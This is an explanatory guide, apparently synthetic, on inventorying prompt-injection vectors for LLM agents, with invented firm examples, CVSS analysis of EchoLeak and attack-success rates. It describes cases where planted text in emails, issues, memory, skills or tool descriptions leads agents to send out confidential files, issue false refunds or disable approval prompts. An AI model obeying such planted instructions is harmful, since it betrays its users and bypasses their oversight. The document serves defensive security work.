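# Attack-surface inventories for LLM agents: listing, rating and prioritising injection vectors

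## What an injection inventory records

An injection inventory is a table of the channels through which an attacker can get text, images or other content to an LLM agent. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that can call tools, and so act on files, accounts or other systems. Each channel is a risk because of prompt injection, in which the model treats an attacker's content as instructions. The table has one row for each channel on each agent. Each row lists who can write to the channel, the harm they could cause through it, ratings of how easily an attack works and whether anyone would notice it in time, and the current state of the defences.

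### Why an agent follows text that it only meant to read

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a store and reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its parameters, for example to search the inbox for last week's invoices. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context window, the text the model reads whenever it produces output. The loop then repeats with a longer context.

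All of an agent's input ends up in one context window. A conventional program can take its settings through one interface and its data through another, but an agent's developer can only use labels to separate the system prompt, the request and the search results. The model processes the labels and text as a single sequence, so it can treat a sentence in an email as if it came from the developer. Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this lack of isolation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust.

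Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by telling the database in advance which part is data, so that the database never interprets that part as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from commands, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, though this is a judgement about likelihood and not a proof. Each row in an inventory therefore needs room for a defence that works only some of the time.

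Prompt injection is direct if the attacker types to the model. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might tell the customer-service chatbot to forget the catalogue and answer only in rhyme. Injection is indirect if the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a mild case in which an employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate's CV contains a line, which the employer may never see, telling the model to call this candidate the best fit for the post.

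Until 2023, most work on the subject assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) demonstrated indirect attacks on real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. The attacker had no direct interface to the system and only needed to place text where the system was likely to retrieve it. An inventory therefore starts from channels, because a list of the agent's users would miss an attacker who has never used the agent. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, calls an attacker who controls a web page, document or third-party service that the agent consumes the malicious content provider.

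An injection vector is a channel through which an attacker can get such content into an agent's context. This definition excludes poisoned training data, which Wang and colleagues count as a form of prompt injection, along with poisoned document stores. A document store belongs in the inventory because it feeds the context window. Training data changes the model before the agent exists, and the firm that runs the agent usually cannot inspect it, so it needs a different kind of record.

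### One row, read column by column

This example uses an invented firm and invented numbers. The firm has three agents: a mail assistant, a coding agent and a customer-support agent. Together they read eight channels. The mail assistant reads employees' inboxes, searches the firm's shared files, and drafts and sends replies. One of its rows in the inventory appears below, with the columns listed vertically to fit the page.

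| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Mail assistant |
| Channel | Body text of email from outside the firm |
| Who can write to it | Anyone who has an employee's address |
| Reachable action | Find a confidential file and email it to an outsider |
| Exploitability | High |
| Detection | Low |
| Mitigation status | Reduced: a filter scans incoming mail |
| Evidence | In-house test, 40 attempts tuned against the filter: the agent began to send the file 13 times, an alert stopped it once, and the file left 12 times |
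| Date | 14 September 2026 |
| Owner | Head of messaging systems |

Each row pairs one agent with one channel. If outside email reaches both the support agent and another agent, it gets two rows, because the agents have different tools and the same message could do different harm through each. Three agents and eight channels therefore produce at most 24 rows, and fewer if an agent does not read every channel.

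"Who can write to it" names the least privileged person who could plant the content. Here that is nearly anyone. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, grade attackers similarly. Attackers in the lowest grade can post an issue, a code comment or a web page. Those in the next can also publish tools and extensions that an agent may install, and those in the highest can also intercept network traffic. An entry such as "anyone" or "employees in finance" gives the same kind of information in plainer words.

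The reachable action is the worst thing the agent could do with its tools if it obeyed the planted text. It depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the attacker's wording. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC wants developers to treat language models as "confusable deputies", meaning helpers with real authority that an outsider can trick them into misusing. The agency also wants developers to limit what a compromised output can do, which this column records. If the mail assistant could draft replies but not send them, this entry would change even though the model would be no harder to fool.

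Exploitability is how easily and reliably an attacker who can already write to the channel can cause the harmful action. The firm rates it high because 12 of 40 attempts succeeded, an attack success rate of 30%, and a sender whose first message fails can send another for free. Detection is the chance that the defender notices in time to prevent the loss, so an alert that arrives after the file has gone does not count. The firm rates detection low because there was a timely alert in only one of 13 cases.

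Mitigation status takes one of four values. A row is "open" if there is no defence against the attack, "reduced" if a defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, "blocked by design" if the system's structure prevents the action whatever the model outputs, and "removed" if the firm has taken away the channel or the tool. The filter is rated "reduced", although the test shows that a defence with this rating can provide little protection.

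Readers need the last three columns to judge whether to believe the others. The evidence column states the basis for the ratings, and "none" is a legitimate entry because it shows that the ratings are guesses rather than measurements. The date matters because a test result applies to the model, tools and filter in use that day, and a new model version or an extra tool can make it obsolete. The owner is the person who has to act on the row or answer for leaving it alone.

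### Where the columns come from

The left-hand side of the inventory comes from attack-surface measurement. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) advised readers to install only the product features they need, so that less code is open to attack. Howard also listed 17 "attack vectors" in Windows, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more and described an attack surface along three dimensions: targets and enablers (what the attacker wants to control or can use on the way), channels and protocols, and access rights. The inventory's reachable action, channel and "who can write" columns correspond roughly to these dimensions.

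Howard's measure adds up a weight for each instance of a vector. A Windows service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a default service with full rights contributes 2.1. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 in its default configuration and 395.4 after administrators had followed Microsoft's lockdown checklist. The decrease fits Howard and colleagues' report that the Code Red worm did not affect machines locked down this way. But they warn against reading much into the total. With equal weights, a system with many open sockets and no weak file permissions can get the same score as one with the reverse, though the two need entirely different repairs. *Evaluating the Exploitability of Implicit Interactions in Distributed Systems* similarly criticises such metrics for often rating a whole system when the engineer needs to know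 about individual vulnerabilities. For this reason, an inventory keeps its individual entries as well as any total.

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, made the method systematic and came strikingly close to indirect injection sixteen years early. They observed that an attacker can feed a system data indirectly, by altering a file that it will open at some later point, and they counted such files as part of the surface. They also replaced hand-picked weights with a ratio for each resource:

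contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using a resource. Manadhata and colleagues estimate it for a program's methods from the privilege with which each method runs. They divide it by effort, which is the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use the resource. In an inventory, the reachable action replaces damage potential, and who can write to the channel replaces effort. Neither measures how likely an attack is to succeed once the attacker has access. Manadhata and colleagues say explicitly that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. For a language model, the likelihood of success is most of the problem, because two agents with identical channels and tools can differ greatly in how often they obey a planted instruction. The inventory therefore needs a separate column for exploitability.

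The detection rating comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which reliability engineers developed in the late 1950s for military equipment. A team lists the ways a component or process could fail and rates each one on a worksheet. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the method's wide use in the aerospace and automotive industries and its arrival in healthcare in the early 1990s. A recent example using hospital data, *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detectability, where a high detectability score means a poor chance of catching the failure before it does harm. Writing "low" for a poor chance of detection, as in the mail row, avoids the confusion of a reversed scale.

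An injection inventory keeps FMEA's severity rating, recorded as the action an injection can reach. FMEA's occurrence rating is less suitable because it measures how often a failure happens under normal operating conditions. That suits a valve that sticks once in ten thousand cycles, but an attacker who finds wording that works will soon use it again. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide, and the inventory records how easy the attack is instead.

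The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, rates ten kinds of web application weakness in *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017). Each is rated from 1 to 3 on exploitability, prevalence, detectability and technical impact. Detectability here means how easily someone can find the weakness, which differs from its meaning in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Prevalence describes how common a weakness is across many organisations, so a firm that knows its own systems can leave it out. The threat-agent and business-impact columns read "App Specific" for all ten weaknesses because OWASP cannot know who would attack a particular firm or what the firm stands to lose, so the firm's own inventory records both.

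### Taxonomies, benchmarks and ranked lists

A taxonomy sorts kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Maloyan and Namiot sort injections into coding assistants by delivery, by form and by whether they spread. Such schemes help a team notice a row missing from its inventory, but they contain no facts about the team's own agents. Dehghantanha's table of attack vectors has columns for preconditions and persistence, as an inventory might, but its entries describe agents in general. For example, it lists "writable memory" as a precondition, and a team compiling an inventory has to find out which of its agents meet it.

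A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that researchers use to measure how often attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still does. Its results can go into the evidence column, with a note of how closely the benchmark resembles the firm's agent. Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks state the whole task in the user's prompt, so a defence can score well by making the agent disregard whatever it reads, even though a mail assistant that ignored the contents of emails would be useless. Their benchmark, AgentPI, uses tasks in which the agent must act on what it finds, and none of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

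A ranked risk list orders weaknesses by their importance to a typical organisation. Injection ranks first on OWASP's 2017 web list, with a score of 8.0, and insufficient logging ranks last, with 4.0. OWASP keeps a separate list for LLM applications. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) states that the list does not replace an organisation's own risk analysis. Although it ranks last, insufficient logging could well be the most urgent repair at the invented firm, where 12 of 13 hijacked runs of the mail assistant ended with the file leaving the firm.

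### What the table is for

The inventory should help the firm decide whether to ship an agent, what to fix first and what to accept. Its one row suggests that the mail assistant should not ship as it stands, because any stranger can write to it and nearly a third of attempts end in the loss of a confidential file. The row also shows that the harm depends on the assistant sending mail without approval, so a version that only drafts replies might ship this month while work on the filter continues.

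Deciding what to fix first requires comparing rows of the inventory, and the row with the easiest attack need not come first. A channel that only suppliers can reach but that leads to a payment may need fixing before one that anyone can exploit to spoil a meeting summary.

Acceptance is the decision firms most often make by default, by never discussing the risk. If the NCSC is right, any agent that reads outside content and can do harm will carry some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after current mitigations. The firm then has to decide how much of it to accept. The inventory records that decision with its owner's name and a date, so a colleague who disagrees knows whom to ask and which test to repeat.

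## Listing every channel an attacker can write to

To build the inventory, a team lists its agents and everything that enters each agent's context, identifies who can write to each source, and traces which actions the content can influence. Listing what enters the context takes the longest, because an agent reads a lot that never appears on its user's screen.

### From agents to rows

A firm knows about the agents it has built or bought, but employees also install their own. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that finds such agents on company computers, partly by looking for their configuration files. Many of these files concern Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to any agent that connects to them. A user can declare a server for a whole account, or for a single project in a file stored with the project's code. The detector's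 catalogue covers only the account-wide files, so it misses servers declared only for a project. A firm that relied on this kind of scan could list a coding agent without knowing about some of the agent's tools.

For the second step, the best guide to what agents read is *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 agent harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A harness is the software around the model that assembles the context and runs the tools. Some context sources are obvious, such as the user's request and the results of tool calls. Harnesses also automatically load memory files, which carry preferences and project rules from one session to the next, and skills, which are short instruction files for particular tasks. The least obvious sources are details of the working environment. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline add the names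 of files in the working folder, and Claude Code and Kimi CLI add recent commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each change. An outside contributor can choose both the file names and the commit messages. Li and colleagues reported 282 vulnerable context sources across the 12 harnesses, an average of 23.5 per harness.

Few teams will reach that level of detail on a first attempt. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) has a shorter list that works as a starting checklist: issues, documentation, build logs, tool outputs, retrieved documents, package metadata, stored memories and other agents' messages. An office agent also needs entries for images, attachments and calendar data.

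The third step is to name everyone who can write to each source. Teams tend to list the people who are supposed to write there, but a wiki that belongs to the finance department may be open to every contractor with a login. Similarly, the firm's reviewer may approve a tool description once, but the publisher can change the text afterwards, an attack that Maloyan and Namiot list as a "rug pull". The entry for a tool description should therefore name the publisher.

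The last step is to find the reachable action. This may be a new tool call, but *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* also includes subtler results, such as changing the recipient of a message, marking an approval as already given, or handing the task to an agent with more privileges. Because all sources share one context window, any of them can usually influence any tool the agent has at that moment. Rows for the same agent therefore tend to share a reachable action, unless, for example, a separate sub-agent with fewer tools reads the risky material.

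### Three agents and eight rows

At the invented firm, the mail assistant reads inboxes, calendars and shared files. The coding agent edits files in a private code repository and runs commands on a developer's machine. The support agent answers customers' tickets, looks up orders and issues small refunds. If a ticket describes a bug, it also files an issue for the developers. Each of the eight channels feeds only one agent, so the inventory has eight rows.

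| Agent | Channel | Who can write to it | Reachable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Email bodies | Anyone who has an employee's address | Email a confidential file to an outsider |
| Mail assistant | Calendar invitations | Anyone who has an employee's address | Email a confidential file to an outsider |
| Mail assistant | Shared files | Employees, and suppliers with access to a shared folder | Email a confidential file to an outsider |
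| Coding agent | Issue text | Employees; any customer, through the support agent | Run commands on a developer's machine and copy access keys |
| Coding agent | Repository instruction files | Developers; any employee, any customer and the tool's publisher, through the coding agent | The same, in every later session on that repository |
| Coding agent | Third-party tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Send source code or access keys to the publisher |
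| Support agent | Ticket text | Any customer | Disclose another customer's orders, or issue a false refund |
| Support agent | Attachments | Any customer | Disclose another customer's orders, or issue a false refund |

The coding agent's three rows are a simplification. Judging by Li and colleagues' count, a real inventory would need several more, with file names and commit messages among the first to add.

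### How much one row should cover

"Web content" is too broad to be one row in the inventory. It covers a supplier's documentation, which only the supplier's staff can edit, and forum comments, which anyone can write. A single exploitability rating would be wrong for at least one of them, and nobody could say what securing "web content" would involve.

Making the rows too narrow is worse, because a list of payloads (the exact texts an attacker might plant) could never be completed. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows around 10^250 texts of 50 tokens. Their collection of public attack datasets contains 444,498 attack instructions after they removed exact duplicates. An attacker can also easily reword any of these, so a row for one wording would quickly become obsolete.

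Using one row per technique would keep the inventory finite, but PIAtlas's 34 techniques would turn the firm's eight rows into 272. The 34 rows for email bodies would all have the same writers, reachable action and owner. Technique counts also vary. Maloyan and Namiot give 42 in their abstract and 31 in their list of contributions.

A workable rule is to split a row only if its parts differ in who can write to them, what harm they can lead to, or which defence covers them. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) apply a similar test in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy risks. They count a database table and a plain file as separate surfaces, even if both hold the same figures, because the table has its own access policy and the file usually does not.

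The rule explains why the firm lists ticket text and attachments separately. The same customers write both and could do the same harm with either, but a filter that scans ticket text may be unable to read words inside an attached picture. Calendar invitations also get their own row because the firm's mail filter scans only message bodies. If the firm later bought a filter that covered invitations equally well, it could merge that row with the one for email.

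### How published schemes divide the attacks

Existing taxonomies do not offer a team an agreed set of rows for its inventory. Damianakis and Psounis counted more than a dozen taxonomies of prompt injection and the related practice of jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. These taxonomies classify attacks by incompatible criteria, including the attacker's knowledge of the model, how the attacker generates the text, the route of delivery and the kind of damage. The lists from standards bodies have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

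Maloyan and Namiot's first dimension, the delivery vector, is the closest match to the channels in an inventory. It separates direct injection, indirect injection (through repositories, documentation or web pages) and attacks on protocols, including poisoned tool descriptions. Their second dimension, modality, covers plain text, attacks on the agent's understanding of code, and images, audio or video. The third, propagation, separates attacks that finish in one interaction, attacks that persist and attacks that spread themselves. The scheme covers only coding assistants, so it is little help to the invented firm with calendar invitations or refunds.

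Wang and colleagues sort 37 attack papers mainly by how the attacker produces the text, with hand-written rules in 23 cases and automated search in 14. That distinction matters for testing, but it doesn't affect which rows belong in an inventory. They also divide attack surfaces into direct, indirect and supply-chain injection, and they place documents that an agent retrieves from an indexed store in the supply-chain group. A planted instruction in one of the firm's shared files is therefore an indirect injection if the mail assistant finds the file with an ordinary search tool, but a supply-chain injection if it retrieves the file from an indexed store. The writer and the harm are the same in both cases, so an inventory should keep one row for both.

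PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery, the attacker's goal and the search method. Its six classes describe how injected text works on the model: manipulating the instruction itself, imitating a more trusted source, obfuscation, social engineering, framing a scenario, and forcing a particular form of output. An attacker could send all six through one channel, such as a support ticket. The scheme is therefore most useful once the inventory's rows exist, for checking whether testers have tried different kinds of attack on a given row.

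Damianakis and Psounis have some evidence that tests often fail to do so. Obfuscation appeared in 5.4% of the 4,663 attack templates they took from standard benchmarks, but in 68.7% of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. A language model labelled the templates. One of the researchers also labelled 300 by hand, and using these to correct for the model's errors lowers the 68.7% to 63.2%. The competition sample over-represents attempts that got the assistant to send an email, so it is not representative of all the contestants' attempts.

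They also conjecture that attacks built in the same way occupy distinct regions when their text is converted into numerical coordinates. If so, a tester could sample every region instead of making small changes to one known attack. In their experiment, clusters of attacks agreed with the PIAtlas labels about halfway between chance and a perfect match. But two templates that used identical techniques and came from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time. The regions seem to reflect each benchmark's writing style as well as its techniques, so they are not yet a reliable guide for testers.

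### Channels that persist and channels that relay

Most planted text disappears from the context when the session ends, but it becomes harder to remove if the agent copies it somewhere that later sessions will read. Li and colleagues describe each context source by its content, its role (a label that shows the model how much authority the text has) and its scope (a single session, one project, or everything the user does with the agent). They then look for ways planted text can move to a source with a higher role or a wider scope. For example, a web page that has little authority and is relevant to only one session might lead an agent to add a line to its own memory file, which has more authority and loads in every session.

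The role matters because practice can differ from documentation. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents, which give no authority to tool results, retrieved pages, other agents' messages or automatically extracted memories. Yet 7 of the 12 harnesses that Li and colleagues studied load skill names and descriptions in the highest role. A team should check what its own harness does before recording in the inventory that the model will treat a source only as data.

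Stored text also loses the record of where it came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that a model cannot reliably identify the source of a passage once several sources share a context. If the agent then saves a summary, a stranger's text may later appear to have come from the user. Lahjouji and Colaco add that memory from one person's session can appear in another's.

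Configuration files are the other common place where an attack can persist. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that allowed text in an issue to make the assistant edit its own settings so that later actions ran without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly. Before the fix, an inventory should have given the settings file its own row and listed the assistant as one of the file's writers.

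Relayed content raises the same problem between agents. The invented firm's issue tracker is private, and its first entry for "who can write" was "employees". But the support agent files issues, and it writes them from customers' tickets. A customer who has never seen the tracker can therefore get text to the coding agent. The firm can find such routes with a simple rule:

writers of a channel = people who can write to it directly + writers of every channel read by an agent that can write to it

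The firm applies the rule to every row and repeats it until no entry changes. In the first pass, it adds "any customer" to the writers of issue text, because the support agent reads tickets and writes issues. It also adds all employees and the tool's publisher to the writers of the repository instruction files, because the coding agent reads issues and tool descriptions and can edit those files. In the second pass, it adds "any customer" to the instruction files too, because customers now count as writers of issues. A third pass changes nothing. Text from a public web form can therefore reach the instruction files in two steps, although they had looked like the safest of the coding agent's channels because only developers could edit them directly.

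These entries record which attacks are possible without estimating how likely they are. The planted text has to survive the support agent's rewriting and then cause the coding agent to edit a file, and either step might fail nearly every time. Testing the whole route would show how often it works. Until the firm does that, the evidence column should list the whole route as untested.

### Machine-readable inventories

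Keeping all this up to date by hand is tedious, so several groups have proposed formats that software could fill in. These formats build on the software bill of materials, a file that lists the packages and versions inside a program. OWASP's version for agents, the Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), is now part of the Agent Control Standard, an open specification for monitoring agents and intervening in what they do. The standard went public as version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), a post from Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the standard. Fogel argues that an agent's inventory has to be live because the agent's components change while it runs. Pillar sells products in this area, but the argument is sound, since a harness can load new skills mid-task.

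OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* lists six kinds of component: software packages, models, capabilities (which include MCP servers and other agents), knowledge sources, memory and tools. Discovering, removing or changing any of these except a software package triggers an update. The file records a name, description, schema and search settings for a knowledge source, and details such as type, size and path for memory. It has no field for who can write to either one or for the harm their content could cause.

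OWASP's draft *AgBOM with CycloneDX* shows the gap in its example file for an invented finance agent. (CycloneDX is an existing format for bills of materials.) The file lists the scope of the agent's web search tool as "read-only", which accurately describes what the tool can do to the web. But for an injection inventory, web search is the agent's most exposed channel, because anyone who can publish a page may be able to write to it. The file also lists a tool that runs Python code, but doesn't link it to web search.

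Other proposals fill parts of the gap. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) records each tool's name, description and parameters as separate items, on the grounds that this text directly affects the agent's plans. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes including system prompts and a hash of the agent's initial memory. The hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does, would reveal an alteration but not who made it. This proposal has no working software yet.

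*AgentFlow* (2026) argues for recording relations as well as components: which agent can call which tool, which resources the tool can access, and how memory passes on information. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) stores such relations as a graph and follows them from a suspicious input to later actions, memory and other agents. The invented firm's rule about writers needs this kind of data, and a program could use a graph to apply it.

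*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) comes closest to the inventory's own columns. It has fields for each tool's permissions and side effects, the approvals it needs, what the agent remembers, and how far to trust its retrieval sources. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and report that it reveals all the applicable risk categories in their study, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they both chose the risk categories and decided which fields a reviewer would need to notice each one. A better reason to use the format is that reviewers can mark a field "unknown", which is more honest than leaving it blank.

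For now, a firm can reasonably generate its list of agents, tools and memory stores from a bill of materials, then add the writers and reachable actions itself. Labelling a source as trusted or untrusted does not replace naming its writers. The invented firm, for example, would have labelled its private issue tracker "trusted".

### How missing rows come to light

Public vulnerability reports are an easy place to start. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines security advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files and email. Four of them concern text that reached the context by a route the designers had treated as harmless: details of a Slack channel, headers from an error log, the name of a linked resource, and parts of a file path. Few people would list any of these among the documents an agent reads. A team can check each advisory about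 its own agent, or a similar one, against its inventory. If no row would have covered the problem, the inventory has a gap.

A more direct method is to inspect what the model receives. Li and colleagues built a tool that reads a harness's source code to find possible context sources, then runs the harness to check that each one reaches the model. A firm without such a tool can do a rougher version by hand. It puts a different harmless marker word in every source it can think of, gives the agent a week of ordinary work, and searches the logs of the model's input for the markers. It should also read a sample of the logs in full, because markers can only confirm sources the firm has already thought of.

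The invented firm's first draft had six rows, and it added two more after checking its logs. One was for calendar invitations, whose text entered the mail assistant's context each time an employee asked about the day's meetings. The other was for third-party tool descriptions, several of which appeared at the start of every coding session, including those of tools the agent never used.

Logs can also miss channels. Some harnesses load a memory file only when the agent opens the folder that contains it, so logs from a week of work in other folders would not show the file. A firm that has the harness's source code can find this rule there.

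Later changes can also open new channels. Dutta and Moharir tested a program that compares two versions of an agent's file, and it correctly identified all 33 changes they had made, such as an added tool or a missing approval step. But they made those changes in the file itself. If a developer connects a new MCP server and nobody records it there, the comparison will find nothing. The firm therefore has to check its logs again whenever an agent gets a new model, harness or tool.

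## Rating how easily each channel is exploited

A single exploitability rating combines at least five quantities: who can write to the channel, how much skill the attack takes, whether a user has to do anything, how often one attempt succeeds, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Two channels can therefore share a rating but need different fixes. For example, a stranger may be able to email the mail assistant a hundred times with a low chance of success each time, while a tool's publisher gets only a few attempts with a high chance of success. Limiting how much outside mail the assistant reads would help against the stranger but not the publisher.

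A team should write down the five quantities before combining them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual reference for rating software flaws, scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The five exploitability metrics in version 4.0 match the five quantities only loosely.

| Quantity | Entry for the mail assistant's email row | Nearest CVSS 4.0 metric |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone who has an employee's address | Attack Vector and Privileges Required |
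| Skill | Rewording known attacks until one passes the filter | Attack Complexity, in part |
| User action | An employee asks about recent mail | User Interaction |
| Success per attempt | A measured rate | Attack Requirements, as a yes or no |
| Attempts available | 100 a month | None |

Attacker skill deserves the least weight. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification (2023), scorers must assume that the attacker already knows everything about the vulnerability. That assumption also suits prompt injection, because once one attacker finds wording that works, others can copy it.

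### EchoLeak under the CVSS metrics

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an outsider could exploit it by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow instructions hidden in the email. Its answer then made the employee's software send confidential details to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking anything. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

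Two of the version 4.0 metrics are easy to fill in. Attack Vector records how remote the attacker can be. Its value is Network because the email can come from anywhere on the internet. Privileges Required is None because the attacker needs no account at the victim's organisation.

For User Interaction, Passive fits EchoLeak better than None, even though people usually call it a "zero-click" attack, because it worked only if an employee asked Copilot a question. In CVSS 4.0, None means that no human except the attacker takes part. Passive covers ordinary user actions, such as opening a web page that an attacker has altered. Active covers specific, conscious steps, such as dismissing a security warning.

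Attack Complexity is High if the attacker has to get round a security measure and Low if not. Reddy and Gujral list three measures that EchoLeak defeated: an injection classifier, a filter that removes outside links from answers, and a browser rule that blocks unapproved websites. On balance, High seems the better rating, because an attacker who ignored those measures would have failed. Low is also arguable, because the specification gives lower complexity to attacks that need no customising for each target, and the same email could presumably have worked against many organisations.

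Attack Requirements covers conditions the attack depends on that are not security measures. Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email when answering a question the attacker didn't choose, which suggests the value Present. A scorer who thought Copilot would retrieve the email for nearly any question could justify None.

Microsoft's published score of 9.3 is not based on this reasoning, because it is a CVSS 3.1 score. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the record, in which Microsoft chose low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. Version 3.1 has no Attack Requirements metric, and its only values for user interaction are None and Required. Under its formula, changing complexity to High lowers the score from 9.3 to 7.5. Also changing user interaction to Required lowers it to 6.9, which moves the same email attack from Critical to Medium. Because the two versions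 use different scales, EchoLeak's 9.3 is not directly comparable with a version 4.0 score for a firm's own agent.

### Where chance enters

An injection with the same wording often works on some attempts and fails on others, because the language model's output is partly random and the surrounding context varies. An ordinary software exploit usually works every time or fails every time on a given system.

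CVSS has little room for how often an attack succeeds. FIRST states that Attack Complexity has nothing to do with how many attempts an attacker needs. Attack Requirements comes closer. One of its examples of the value Present is a race condition, which an attacker can exploit only if two operations happen to run in a particular order, so the attack may need several launches. A model that only sometimes follows a planted instruction is similar. But Present covers both an attack that works once in a hundred attempts and one that works six times in ten, even though an attacker targeting the invented firm would probably give up on the first and succeed with the second within a morning.

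The metrics are still useful for describing access and user action, where they force a team to be specific. To measure the success rate, the team has to run the attack repeatedly and count how often it works.

### Rates from tests of real agents

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, the open-source agent for files and email, with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a computer's files. Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, including emailing out the owner's passport scan, refunding every recent charge, and deleting the agent's own workspace. They wrote 88 cases for each model, 76 with planted content and 12 without, and averaged the results over five runs.

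Most tests had two phases, run in separate sessions. In the first, the researchers tried to plant content in something the agent keeps, such as its long-term memory or the identity files that describe its owner and rules. In the second, they sent a request that could lead the agent to take a harmful action. For example, they planted a false record that the owner regularly issued batches of refunds, then asked for the usual refunds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

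Each cell below has two percentages: how often the agent accepted the injection, and how often it then carried out the harmful action.

| Vector | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 75.0 / 80.0 | 100 / 85.0 | 98.3 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 |
| Same conversation | 100 / 40.0 | 100 / 83.3 | 100 / 76.7 | 100 / 80.0 |
| Identity files | 65.4 / 60.8 | 96.2 / 76.2 | 85.4 / 91.5 | 89.2 / 93.1 |
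| Skill, text only | 100 / 3.3 | 100 / 35.0 | 100 / 40.0 | 100 / 75.0 |
| Skill, executable script | 100 / 100 | 100 / 77.1 | 100 / 98.6 | 100 / 100 |

Executable skills succeeded at least 77% of the time on every model. Most of the models ran the script without reading it, so this vector is closer to ordinary malicious software than to prompt injection, and a model's resistance to planted text gives no protection. Text in a skill's description worked only if the model acted on it, and it succeeded 75.0% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 but 3.3% on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 took the harmful action in 10.0% of runs with nothing planted, so there is no sign that text skills helped the attacker on that model.

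The acceptance rates for skills are 100% by definition, because Wang, Tu and colleagues counted installation as acceptance. The rates therefore do not measure how often a user would install a stranger's skill, which belongs under access in an inventory.

A team also can't safely multiply the success rates of the two phases to get an overall rate. For long-term memory on Opus 4.6, multiplying 75.0% by 80.0% gives 60%, but the actual overall rate must have been about 48%. That figure follows from the reported rates of 44.2% for the memory and conversation vectors combined and 40.0% for the conversation vector alone, since the two vectors have equal numbers of cases. The researchers measured the second phase separately, with the planted content already in place. One possible reason for the gap is that an agent writes down a weaker version of the planted text than the attacker would have written.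 Whatever the cause, the gap is a good reason to test a whole route from start to finish.

The order of the vectors also depends on the model. Executable skills rank first by a wide margin on Opus 4.6. On GPT-5.4, long-term memory (85.0%) and the current conversation (83.3%) both led to harm more often than executable skills (77.1%), once the agent had accepted them. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the rate for executable skills on GPT-5.4 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

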